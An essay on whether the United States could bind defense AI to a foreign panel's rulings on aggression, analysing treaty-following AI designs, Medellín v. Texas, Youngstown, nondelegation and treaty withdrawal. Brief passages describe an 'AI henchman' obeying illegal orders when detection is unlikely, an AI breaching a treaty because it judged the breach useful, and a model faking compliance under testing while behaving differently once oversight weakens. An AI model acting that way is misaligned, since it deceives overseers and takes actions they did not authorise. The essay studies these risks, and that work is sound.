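# Constitutional and sovereignty objections to binding national defense AI to foreign bodies

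## What it would mean to bind a defense AI to an outside body

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and run cyber attacks, and a state that builds such a system also decides what the system will refuse to do. It could build its defense AI (any AI system that its forces use to plan, support or carry out military operations) to refuse to help with aggression against another country. The government that deploys the AI could decide for itself which operations count as aggression, or it could leave that decision to an outside body, meaning a court, panel, council or agency that it does not control, such as the International Court of Justice in The Hague. No state has publicly chosen to leave the decision to an outside body. The proposal to do so grew out of academic work on AI systems that obey the law, and it faces objections much older than AI about who may make law, who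 commands the army and what a state may sign away.

### Law-following and treaty-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Two agents can be equally loyal to their principal, the person or institution they work for, but treat an illegal order differently. A law-following AI refuses the order, while an "AI henchman", as the article calls it, carries it out whenever breaking the law serves the principal and the risk of detection is low enough.

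The case for refusal is strongest in government. Penalties after the fact restrain officials poorly, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, attribute partly to immunity doctrines, indemnification and the prospect of a pardon. A human officer may still fear prison or disgrace, or may just refuse. An AI that only carries out its principal's intentions has no such reason to hesitate, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build in refusal beforehand.

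*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a working paper of the Institute for Law & AI, extends the idea to treaties. It describes an agent that follows instructions except where an act would breach one named treaty. The simplest way to build this agent uses the written reasoning that many current models produce before they act. The agent checks a goal or planned step for treaty problems, finds the provision that might apply, and works through its plausible readings. If the text leaves doubt, the agent consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty designates. It then estimates how likely a breach is, compares that with the level of legal risk the parties have accepted, and refuses or proceeds. Under this scheme, the treaty is a design limit on the AI, and only the states have legal obligations.

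The evidence is mixed on whether engineers can make such a limit hold. AI-written briefs entered anonymously in the 2025 Jessup international law moot court competition earned average to superior scores. But Maas and Olasunkanmi also report experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis in which models correctly described the method for identifying customary international law and then failed to apply it. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) considers law-following AI legally workable but doubts that it would last, because a model may learn to look compliant during tests and behave differently once oversight weakens. *Mind The Gap* (2026) likewise identifies a technical gap in the assumption that an AI can reflect on a legal issue and decide to refuse. The constitutional objections would remain even if engineers solved these problems.

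### Why not let the government interpret the law itself?

A state might want the limit for selfish reasons. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a future in which the United States obtains powerful AI well before its rivals. A rival that expects the United States to use that AI to destroy it may decide to attack first. An American promise of restraint would help only if the rival believed it. The rival would have reason for doubt, because the gains from breaking the promise could far outweigh any damage to America's reputation, and the officials who made it will leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest therefore go beyond costly signals and also consider "foreclosure guarantees," steps that would make the promise very hard to break even if the state wanted to. They argue that restraint deserves consideration as one option, without claiming that it is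 the best strategy.

An AI that will not help with an attack comes closer to guaranteeing that a state will not attack than a speech does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists agreements on model behavior among its options and gives "The model will not execute military first-strikes" as one sample term. States could check that a rival had trained its model to the agreed specification by re-running part of the training, but current tests cannot establish how a model is disposed to behave.

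Without a limit of this kind, even an honest government may struggle to prove its good faith. Its AI could breach a treaty because an official ordered it to, or because the AI judged the breach useful. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect that outsiders who cannot tell which happened will assume the worst.

All of this depends on who interprets the treaty. Governments that go to war rarely concede that the war is illegal. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it told the United Nations that it was acting in self-defense. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Security Council resolutions going back to 1990 authorized the invasion of Iraq. A defense AI that refused unlawful attacks, but took its definition of "unlawful" from its own government, would have had no reason to refuse to take part in either invasion.

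In the United States, the President can reinterpret the law in ways that bind the whole executive branch. Presidents usually delegate this power to the Attorney General, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, as O'Keefe and colleagues note in their 2025 article. The article considers two ways an AI could avoid relying on the executive's lawyers. It could use its own legal judgment, but it might then reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. Or it could predict what a court would decide, which would tie it to an existing human authority. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. On the law of going to war, for example, American judges have repeatedly declined to decide whether a particular use of force was lawful. With so little case law to predict from, the executive's own interpretation tends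 to prevail by default.

Congress could still assign this work to domestic judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, should be the first to resolve disputes about the law that governs these AIs. They worry that one eccentric judge might otherwise redirect every government AI at once. Random selection addresses that worry, but the judges would still belong to the state whose attack was in question, and a rival government has little reason to trust them.

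Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that the parties write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an outside tribunal or arbitral body to apply them. The body would build up case law for the AI agents to consult. It could rule on incidents as they happened and decide hypothetical cases in advance. Existing treaties offer models. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the International Whaling Commission can make limited amendments to its own treaty. The World Trade Organization is a less encouraging precedent. Its Appellate Body came to play a large part in interpreting an agreement that had formally reserved a role in interpretation to the member states, and its authority later came under political attack. If a tribunal's interpretations drifted from what the parties meant, the behavior of their AI would drift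 too, and states might withdraw. The paper treats this as a bargain among consenting states and gives little attention to whether a given constitution permits the consent.

Some designs for lawful military AI need no outside body. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to an identified legal person and checking its acts, as they occur, against machine-readable legal instruments. In defense, the scheme would work through an accountable officer in the chain of command. This avoids most of the constitutional problems, but it gives a rival state no protection from the deploying state's own interpretation of the law.

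### An example treaty in four versions

A hypothetical treaty makes the objections easier to test. Under it, several states, including the United States, agree that their defense AI will not help attack another state's territory when a five-member panel that no party controls finds the attack unlawful under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids UN members to use force, or threaten to use it, against another country's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter also permits self-defense against an armed attack and force that the Security Council has authorized, so in practice the panel would spend much of its time deciding whether one of those exceptions applied.

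Suppose a President orders a missile strike on a foreign port and calls it self-defense, but the panel disagrees by three votes to two. What happens next depends on how tightly the treaty binds the AI.

| Version | What the AI does with the order | What the government can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its operators the panel's opinion, then does as they say | Read the opinion and strike anyway |
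| Text | Compares the strike with the treaty's fixed wording and refuses if it finds a breach, whatever the panel has said | Train the AI toward a more convenient reading |
| Ruling | Refuses, because the panel has ruled | Alter or replace the AI, in breach of the treaty |
| Lock | Refuses, and no one can alter it without the panel's consent | Strike with forces that do not depend on the AI |

The text version keeps foreign judges out, but it again leaves each state to interpret its own obligations. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that are completely indifferent to the national interest when a clause has several defensible readings. Two parties' AIs could then read Article 2(4) differently, each in its owner's favor. The ruling version removes that temptation but raises a constitutional problem, because decisions that nobody could foresee at signing would determine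 what an American military system does.

The lock would give the panel power over the AI's design as well as its decisions. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a technical way to do this, in which agents regularly connect to a certified server that audits their legal judgments, and certified models can't be changed. In the example treaty, the panel would control whether the model could be unlocked. Maas and Olasunkanmi also see the pace of development as a difficulty, since locking one model achieves little if the lock doesn't cover its successor.

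These four degrees describe how far the AI is bound, which is separate from the legal force of the document behind it. States could sign a non-binding joint statement and still build their AI to treat its terms as hard law. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this hybrid may be a new form of commitment. A fully binding treaty, meanwhile, might require only advice.

### How the United States would join

The US Constitution lets the President make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present consent. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the President then ratifies the treaty. The United States also enters many international agreements without a two-thirds vote, some with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress and some on the President's authority alone. Treaties are supreme law under the Constitution, alongside federal statutes, but courts apply a treaty directly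 only if it is self-executing, meaning that it needs no further statute.

The example treaty would affect powers that Congress and the President share. Congress declares war, raises and funds the armed forces, and makes the rules that govern them. The President conducts diplomacy and, as commander in chief, has command authority, the legal power to give those forces binding orders. The text of the Constitution does not settle every conflict between the two branches.

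When the President and Congress conflict, courts turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held that he lacked the power. Justice Robert Jackson agreed in a separate opinion that has become more influential than the Court's own. He sorted presidential acts into three categories by their relation to Congress. A President who acts with Congress's express or implied authorization is at his strongest, because he has his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he must rely on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority or where its distribution is uncertain. A President who defies the express or implied will of Congress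 is at his "lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the same matter.

Jackson's scheme only partly answers the port strike case. If a statute required the Pentagon to build AI that obeys the panel, a President who ordered engineers to remove that limit would be in the weakest category, and would have to show that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach. But Jackson's categories divide power between the President and Congress, and none of them covers a foreign panel. Even acting together, the President and Congress can give the panel only the powers that the Constitution lets them give away.

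### Three kinds of obstacle

Objections to the example treaty differ in what it would take to remove them. Only an amendment, or a change in how courts read the constitution, can remove a constitutional bar. For instance, the US Constitution requires a President to be at least thirty-five, and no statute or treaty can lower that age.

A statutory obstacle exists when a needed law is missing or an existing one stands in the way, and ordinary lawmaking or treaty ratification can remove it. For example, the Senate consented to the Genocide Convention in 1986 on the condition that Congress make genocide a federal crime before the United States ratified it. Congress passed that law in October 1988, President Reagan signed it in early November, and the United States ratified the convention later that month.

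An obstacle is political when people who have the legal power to agree refuse to do so. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how states should interpret treaties, but has never ratified it, even though the State Department has said that it codifies existing customary law. The President and the Senate could complete the ratification whenever they chose.

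A doctrine can also be unsettled, so that nobody can yet say what kind of obstacle it creates. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring law-following AI in the executive branch would intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law for that branch. If courts found that it did, the Constitution would bar the requirement; otherwise, Congress could impose it by ordinary statute. That question concerns an AI that follows American law, and the President would have a stronger objection to one that refused his order because of a foreign panel's three-to-two vote.

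## Why treaties and international judgments do not bind by themselves

If the panel votes three to two against the port strike, the United States has an international duty to respect the ruling because it joined the treaty that created the panel. But the ruling usually would not be law inside the United States. Very few recent US treaties are self-executing, and nearly all the others have required legislation from Congress.

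The leading case on the judgments of international courts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Opponents of the example treaty would probably cite it first, although it concerned a death sentence, not war.

### The Avena judgment

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which the United States ratified in 1969, requires the police to tell arrested foreigners "without delay" that they may have their consulate notified. The United States also joined an Optional Protocol that let the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decide disputes about the convention.

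In June 1993 Texas police arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen who had lived in the United States since preschool, for the murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He confessed in writing within hours. Nobody told him he could contact the Mexican consulate. A Texas court sentenced him to death. He raised the consular violation after his first appeal had failed, and the state courts held that he should have raised it at trial.

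Mexico took the United States to the ICJ over his case and others like it. In its *Avena* judgment of March 2004, the ICJ found that the United States had breached the convention and owed 51 Mexican prisoners "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, even where state rules barred late claims. It let the United States choose how to provide that review. In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), which involved foreigners whom *Avena* did not name, the Supreme Court read the convention differently and held that states could apply their ordinary deadlines to such claims.

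President George W. Bush tried to comply with *Avena* and prevent similar cases. On February 28, 2005, he signed a memorandum declaring that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". On March 7, the United States withdrew from the Optional Protocol, ending its consent to new ICJ cases about the convention (Garcia 2008, *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal’s Judgment*). Texas's highest criminal court held that neither the ICJ's judgment nor the President's memorandum was federal law that could displace the state's rules. Medellín appealed to the Supreme Court, and the Bush administration supported him.

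### Why the judgment was not domestic law

Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, looked to the treaties underlying the judgment to decide whether it also had automatic effect in American courts. The Optional Protocol gave the ICJ power to hear disputes but did not specify what effect its judgments would have. A state can agree to appear before a tribunal without promising to obey it, as the members of the North American Free Trade Agreement had done with some of their arbitration panels.

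The duty to obey came from Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. Roberts agreed with the executive branch that this phrase was a promise of future action by a government's political branches. He thought the drafters would have written something closer to "shall" or "must" if they had meant to instruct judges. The ICJ's statute did not help Medellín either, because it makes judgments binding only between the parties to a case, and only states can be parties.

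Roberts relied most on Article 94(2) of the UN Charter. When a state ignores an ICJ judgment, the other side may go to the Security Council, which may act if it thinks action necessary. The Charter offers no other remedy, and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution. The President and the Senate knew this when they accepted the Charter. Roberts reasoned that if American judges had to enforce ICJ judgments automatically, there would be "nothing to veto" and the United States would lose the option of refusing to comply.

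The United States has used that option in a case about force. In June 1986, the ICJ ruled that American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful and that the United States owed reparations. President Reagan decided not to comply, and in October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. A government that lost before the example panel could avoid enforcement the same way if the treaty's only remedy ran through the Security Council.

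Roberts also noted that nobody had identified a country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding domestic law, although 47 countries had joined the Optional Protocol. He worried that Medellín's theory would require American judges to carry out an ICJ judgment even when the Supreme Court thought its reasoning wrong, as it did with *Avena*.

### Why the President could not make it domestic law

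The administration also argued that because the treaties obliged the United States to comply, they implicitly authorized the President to secure compliance. Such authorization would have put the memorandum in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three *Youngstown* categories, where the President acts with Congress's authorization.

In Medellín v. Texas, the U.S. Supreme Court put the President's attempt to enforce an ICJ judgment in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. The Senate consents to a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that the treaty will have no domestic effect by itself. A President who gives it that effect on his own therefore acts against the implied will of the senators who consented. The administration pointed out that Congress had not objected when earlier Presidents handled ICJ rulings. Chief Justice Roberts answered that congressional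 silence helps a President only in Jackson's middle category, and that no earlier President had tried to turn an ICJ judgment into law that displaced state law.

On this reasoning, a treaty obligation can become domestic law in two ways. The President can negotiate a treaty whose terms provide for domestic effect and the Senate can consent to it, or Congress can pass an implementing statute. Both require the President and legislators to act together.

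The administration also relied on the President's power to settle claims between American citizens and foreign governments. Roberts accepted that Presidents had done this for two centuries with Congress's knowledge, but found no precedent for a President ordering state courts to reopen final criminal judgments. Bush also could not rely on his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because *Avena* was not domestic law.

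### Stevens, Breyer and the critics

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the case was closer than Roberts acknowledged. He saw no general presumption against self-execution. He thought "undertakes to comply" fell between clauses that oblige governments to pass legislation and clauses that make a tribunal's decisions directly enforceable. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a clause of the second kind, which ranks the decisions of its seabed disputes chamber with those of each member's highest court. Given the intermediate wording, Stevens preferred to leave the choice to the political branches. He then urged Texas to grant the review voluntarily, since it would burden the state little. Oklahoma had already shown that a willing state could act without a federal order when its governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the 51 prisoners,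 in May 2004 and gave the ICJ's ruling as one of his reasons.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Souter and Ginsburg. He noted that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and listed 29 cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, usually without any treaty wording on the point. He did not expect such wording, because countries bring treaties into domestic law in different ways. Britain almost always needs an act of Parliament, while the Netherlands can apply many treaties directly, so negotiators from dozens of countries have little reason to write a clause about what American judges should do.

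Breyer compared the case to a commercial arbitration. Suppose two companies agree that an arbitrator will decide whether "grain" in their contract includes rye, and the arbitrator decides that it does. From then on, they read the contract as if it said so. The United States had agreed that the ICJ would settle what the consular convention meant, so Breyer would have applied the ICJ's reading to these 51 prisoners. He warned that about 70 other US treaties had similar terms for sending disputes to the ICJ. Roberts objected that Breyer's approach, which weighed several factors for each judgment, would leave senators unsure what they were voting for.

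Scholars disagreed about the history well before the case. Breyer cited Martin Flaherty's argument that the founders wrote the Supremacy Clause to make ratified treaties self-executing, and acknowledged John Yoo's contrary argument. After the decision, Carlos Manuel Vázquez argued in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2008 that the clause creates a presumption of self-execution that only a clear statement in the treaty can overcome. If he is right, Roberts should not have looked for positive signs that the treaties were meant to have domestic effect.

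This criticism is strongest for treaties about inheritance, trade or the rights of prisoners, and much weaker for the example treaty. Breyer's test asked whether a treaty provision "promise[s] not to engage in hostilities", and he thought such a provision was addressed to the political branches. He also thought Congress would be unlikely to make judgments about military hostilities automatically enforceable. So an American court would probably decline to enforce the panel's ruling on the port strike even if Breyer's view had won.

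### What the United States still owed

Mexico returned to the ICJ in June 2008. On July 16 the ICJ ordered the United States to take all necessary measures to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other prisoners while the new case was pending, unless they first received the required review. Texas executed Medellín on August 5.

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 19 January 2009* found unanimously that the United States had breached that order, that *Avena* remained binding, and that domestic law could not excuse the failure to carry it out. But it rejected, by eleven votes to one, Mexico's request for a further interpretation of *Avena*. The *Avena* judgment, issued in 2004, had not required American courts to apply it directly. The United States could choose its own method, including new legislation, provided that it reached the result within a reasonable time. The ICJ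 and the Supreme Court therefore disagreed less than the outcome suggests, since the Supreme Court had decided who in the United States could carry out the judgment, and the ICJ had decided only that the United States must carry it out.

In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Sepúlveda-Amor*, the one dissenter, Sepúlveda-Amor (2009), noted that after almost five years, by Mexico's count, at least 33 of the 51 prisoners had asked American courts for review and only Torres had received it. Arkansas had reduced one other prisoner's death sentence after he agreed to give up his claim. Sepúlveda-Amor hoped that Congress would legislate, but bills to implement *Avena* failed. In July 2011 the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to delay the execution of Humberto Leal García while a bill was pending in the Senate, and Texas executed him the same day. He was one of the five prisoners named in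 the ICJ's 2008 order.

A rival government would find this history discouraging, because most of the prisoners got nothing from the obligation even though the President and every Supreme Court justice had agreed that it existed.

### Does Medellín forbid binding a defense AI?

In *Medellín*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a treaty can give a tribunal's judgments domestic force if its terms do so and the Constitution permits it, and that Congress can do the same by statute, wholesale if it wishes. The Court also expressly left the President free to comply with a non-self-executing treaty "by some other means", so long as those means are constitutional. An opponent of the example treaty might argue that, after *Medellín*, a foreign panel cannot bind the US government and an American defense AI therefore may not obey one, but this overstates the decision.

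The President's freedom to comply by other means matters most for defense AI. Bush had difficulty because compliance depended on Texas judges, who applied Texas law and did not work for him. A defense AI belongs to the federal government, and the people who build and operate it answer to the Secretary of Defense. A President who wanted the AI to comply with the panel could order the Pentagon to design it that way. The order would not displace state law or require any court to act.

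A footnote in Roberts's opinion describes a modest precedent. After the ICJ drew the maritime boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine in 1984, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, issued a rule that followed the ICJ's line. Roberts mentioned this to show how Bush's memorandum differed from earlier practice, and he did not object to the rule. Fishing boundaries are very different from missile strikes, and the example shows only that a federal agency can follow an international ruling in its own work without conflicting with *Medellín*.

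A presidential order would have to respect existing statutes, and if Congress prohibited the arrangement, the President would be in the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest. The order would also be only a policy, which the next President could revoke on the first day in office. If a President overrode the AI and struck the port, *Medellín* suggests that no American court would enforce the panel's ruling against him.

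The four versions of the treaty therefore need different amounts of domestic law. The advice version needs almost none, since officers may already read outside opinions. A President could also order the Pentagon to build the text or ruling version, but only a statute or a self-executing treaty would make the limits law that binds later Presidents. If a President had the lock installed by order, a successor could lawfully revoke that order and still be unable to open the machine without the panel's consent.

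Congress could thus remove the obstacle *Medellín* creates by passing a statute, without a constitutional amendment. Even if a treaty were self-executing, Congress would still have to fund the defense AI, because the Constitution allows the government to spend money only under appropriations made by law.

### Two meanings of "self-executing"

*Treaty-Following AI* describes its scheme as a "self-executing commitment mechanism". Maas and Olasunkanmi mean that AI agents would carry out a treaty's limits automatically, with less need for intrusive inspections. Lawyers use "self-executing" only for a treaty's effect in court. A treaty can be self-executing in either sense without being so in the other.

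The police who arrested Medellín, for example, did not give him the notice that the consular convention required. Stevens and Breyer both thought the convention was self-executing in the legal sense, and the State Department had told the Senate the same in 1969, though Roberts left the point undecided. A treaty-following AI could do the reverse and obey a treaty that no American judge would enforce, by refusing to plan the port strike.

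The distinction also affects what engineers should train the AI to follow. Suppose the Pentagon deployed an AI built to obey American law, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose. After *Medellín*, that AI could reasonably treat the panel's ruling as outside American law and help with the strike. An AI trained to follow the treaty's text would refuse regardless of the treaty's status in domestic courts. Both systems could count as "lawful", so a treaty that relied on AI compliance would need to specify which body of law the AI must follow.

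Training an AI to carry out a treaty, or technical self-execution, does not guarantee lasting compliance either. If the treaty has no domestic force, American law does not stop the government from retraining the AI to ignore it. The other parties would have a complaint under international law, as Mexico did.

### How Congress grants or withholds domestic effect

Congress has decided many times how much force to give the decisions of outside bodies. The law on investment disputes gives them strong effect. When an arbitral tribunal under the Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes orders a government or company to pay, a federal statute tells American courts to enforce the payment as if a state court had ordered it. Roberts cited this law as evidence that Congress "knows how" to give international decisions domestic effect. But it covers only the financial part of an award, and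 a ruling against a missile strike would restrict military action rather than order payment.

The U.S. Supreme Court also cited a closer model, a 1998 statute on the Convention Against Torture. The statute directed the "appropriate agencies" to write regulations carrying out the convention's ban on sending people to countries where they would face torture. Congress could likewise direct the Defense Department to write the example treaty's limits into the specifications for its AI. The duty would then come from an American statute, so officials could not dismiss it as only an international promise.

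When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it added an exception that the convention does not contain. The convention bans chemical weapons and relies on inspectors from an international organization in The Hague. The United States ratified it in 1997, but it is not self-executing, so Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The act made it a federal crime to develop, possess or use chemical weapons, and set out how the inspectors could enter American sites, including with a warrant if an owner refused. The exception lets the President refuse an inspection that he decides may threaten national security. If Congress put a similar clause in a law implementing the example treaty, the ruling version would become the advice version whenever the President invoked the clause.

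Domestic judges would also interpret any implementing law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had charged a woman under the 1998 act for spreading irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, car and mailbox. The Supreme Court held that the act did not cover such an ordinary crime, even though its definition of a chemical weapon closely followed the convention's. If Congress copied Article 2(4) into a statute about defense AI, American judges could read the copied words more narrowly than the panel read the original, unless the statute required them to follow the panel.

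Congress was much more cautious about the World Trade Organization, whose panels decide whether a member's trade measures break its agreements. The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994 approved US membership but gives no effect to any provision of the agreements that conflicts with federal law, and it bars private parties from suing under them. If a WTO panel finds that a federal regulation breaches the agreements, the agency may not change the regulation until the US Trade Representative has consulted the relevant committees of Congress and the public has had a chance to comment. An adverse ruling therefore starts a domestic process that can end in compliance or refusal.

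Under this approach, a ruling by the example treaty's panel would go to the Pentagon and the armed services committees, which would discuss whether to adjust the AI. Trade disputes can wait for that discussion, but a missile strike may be over within the hour, so the statute would have to specify what the AI does in the meantime.

Stevens suggested that Congress might make ICJ judgments enforceable after a waiting period, during which the political branches could step in. His model was a federal law that imposes a 120-day wait before international fishery agreements take effect. For a defense AI, the order would have to be reversed, so that the AI refused as soon as the panel ruled and the President or Congress then had a fixed period in which to lift the refusal. The US government could still overrule the AI, but the rival government would gain some delay and a public decision by named officials.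 That is less than a guarantee, though it may be worth something to a country that fears a surprise attack.

Congress could go further and make every ruling of the panel binding on the Pentagon, leaving the Pentagon no power to lift it. *Medellín* would not bar such a law, but the limits on delegating public power to outsiders might.

### How long the commitment would last

Congress can override even a treaty that has full domestic force. When a federal statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty, American courts apply whichever came later, a rule that the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Medellín*. If Congress passed a later statute ordering the Pentagon to disregard the panel, American courts would apply the statute, but the United States would still be in breach of the treaty under international law.

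In October 1986, less than four months after the ICJ told the United States to stop supporting the Contras in Nicaragua, Congress approved $100 million for them. Americans living in Nicaragua sued to stop the funding, relying on Article 94 of the UN Charter. In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of their case, partly because, as domestic law, Congress's later decision prevailed over the Charter.

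No statute can guarantee that the AI will stay limited forever, because the Constitution does not let one Congress prevent a later one from repealing its laws. A statute would still be more durable than a presidential order, because repealing it requires the agreement of both houses and either the President's signature or the two-thirds majorities that override a veto. Until it is repealed, the President has to obey it. Patell and Guest's worry that officials will leave office or change their minds applies less to a promise made by law, which no single official can cancel.

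The United States could also leave the treaty. Many treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period, which is one year for the North Atlantic Treaty. But the Constitution does not specify who decides. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (Taheran, 2023) reports that Presidents at first sought or received congressional approval, and only gradually began ending treaties alone. The first Trump administration withdrew from at least twelve major agreements, including five treaties that the Senate had approved.

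Courts have avoided deciding whether a President can end a treaty without Congress. When President Carter ended the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political one that judges should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case came too early, because Congress as a body had not yet opposed the President. Taheran argues that the decision leaves room for a case in which Congress has passed a law against withdrawal, and that the President should lose such a case because his power would be at its "lowest ebb".

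Presidents have not conceded that Congress can restrict withdrawal from treaties. The defense authorization act for 2020 barred the use of funds to leave NATO. It also required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. When President Trump signed the act, he issued a statement asserting exclusive constitutional authority over such matters. In May 2020 his administration gave notice of withdrawal from Open Skies without waiting the 120 days, and the Office of Legal Counsel later concluded that the waiting requirement was unconstitutional. In December 2023 Congress went further on NATO and prohibited withdrawal without either the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. *Goldwater* leaves open whether a President must obey such a prohibition.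 If he must, Congress could use an ordinary statute to keep a President from withdrawing from the example treaty on his own, but under the Office of Legal Counsel's view that statute would be unconstitutional.

The other parties to the treaty may not be able to wait for the answer. Taheran explains that under international law, the validity of a notice depends on which official sends it, and one from the President or the Secretary of State is valid whatever Congress has decided. A President who broke an American statute by giving notice could therefore still end the treaty internationally.

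The implementing statute would remain American law after the treaty ended, and if it set out the AI's limits as freestanding duties, those limits would still apply. A statute that only required the AI to obey the panel would offer less protection, since the panel might no longer have authority to rule on American operations.

A government can honor one ruling and avoid later ones by leaving the treaty that gave the court jurisdiction, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Optional Protocol in 2005. The protocol had no withdrawal clause, but the United States left by sending a letter from the Secretary of State to the UN Secretary-General. In a brief that Sepúlveda-Amor later quoted, the government told the Supreme Court that leaving would ensure "no further international legal obligations" to review convictions based on the International Court of Justice's (ICJ) reading of the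 convention. The withdrawal did not undo *Avena*, and the ICJ held that it could still hear a request to interpret that judgment, but Mexico could bring no new cases under the protocol. The United States had also withdrawn its general consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction twenty years earlier, after the court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint.

A President who lost the vote on the port strike could do the same by calling off the strike and giving notice of withdrawal the next morning. Negotiators could make this less attractive by requiring a notice period longer than a presidential term, during which the limits on the AI would still apply. Under the lock version, the panel could refuse to release the AI even after that period ended, although the panel would no longer have legal authority over the United States.

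## Whether Congress may hand the decision to an outside body

Suppose Congress passed the strongest statute that *Medellín* leaves open, one ordering the Pentagon to build defense AI that obeys every ruling of the panel. Opponents could no longer argue that the rulings lacked force in domestic law, but they would argue that Congress had given away power that only Congress, or only American officials, may exercise.

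### The nondelegation doctrine

Article I of the Constitution vests the federal government's legislative powers in Congress. The Supreme Court reads this to mean that Congress may not give its legislative power to anyone else, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine. But no statute can settle every detail, so Congress may leave discretion to those who carry out a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), which upheld a law that let the President adjust tariffs to equalize the costs of foreign and American producers. A statute passes the test if it makes clear what policy the official must pursue and where the official's authority ends.

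The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle in only two cases, both in 1935. In the better known, *Schechter Poultry*, Congress had let President Roosevelt issue "codes of fair competition" for whole industries with almost no guidance on their content. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 *Harvard Law Review* note, points out that the Court has since accepted instructions as loose as to regulate in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity."

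The example treaty does well by this measure, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter and its exceptions give the panel a narrower question than Congress gives to many federal agencies. The difficulty is that an outside body would answer it.

### Outsiders who advise and outsiders who decide

A separate line of Supreme Court cases concerns laws that give regulatory power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. Congress replaced it with a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a federal agency approved, rejected or changed them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the new law because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

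In June 2025, the Supreme Court rejected both kinds of objection, six to three, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a challenge to a telephone subsidy. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications carriers to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. A private nonprofit company estimates the program's costs and adds up the carriers' expected revenues, and those figures determine what share of its revenue each carrier must pay. For the first quarter of 2022, the share was 25.2 percent.

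Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found enough guidance in the statute. The word "sufficient" set both a floor and a ceiling, and Congress had specified whom the program should serve and what sort of services it could fund. The company's role was lawful because the FCC controlled the company. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can overturn its actions. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC to interpret unclear rules. Above all, the FCC reviews the company's estimates, revises them if necessary and sets the final figure itself.

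The challengers replied that the FCC rubber-stamped whatever the company sent. Kagan thought this made no legal difference, because the company's figures could not take effect without the agency's agreement, "regardless of how freely given."

The example panel has almost none of these features. The United States would not appoint most of its members, control its budget or revise its rulings. *Consumers' Research* did not involve a foreign body, and a court could decide that a panel of jurists created by treaty differs from a group of coal companies regulating their competitors. Still, every reason Kagan gave for approving the arrangement was evidence that an American agency remained in charge.

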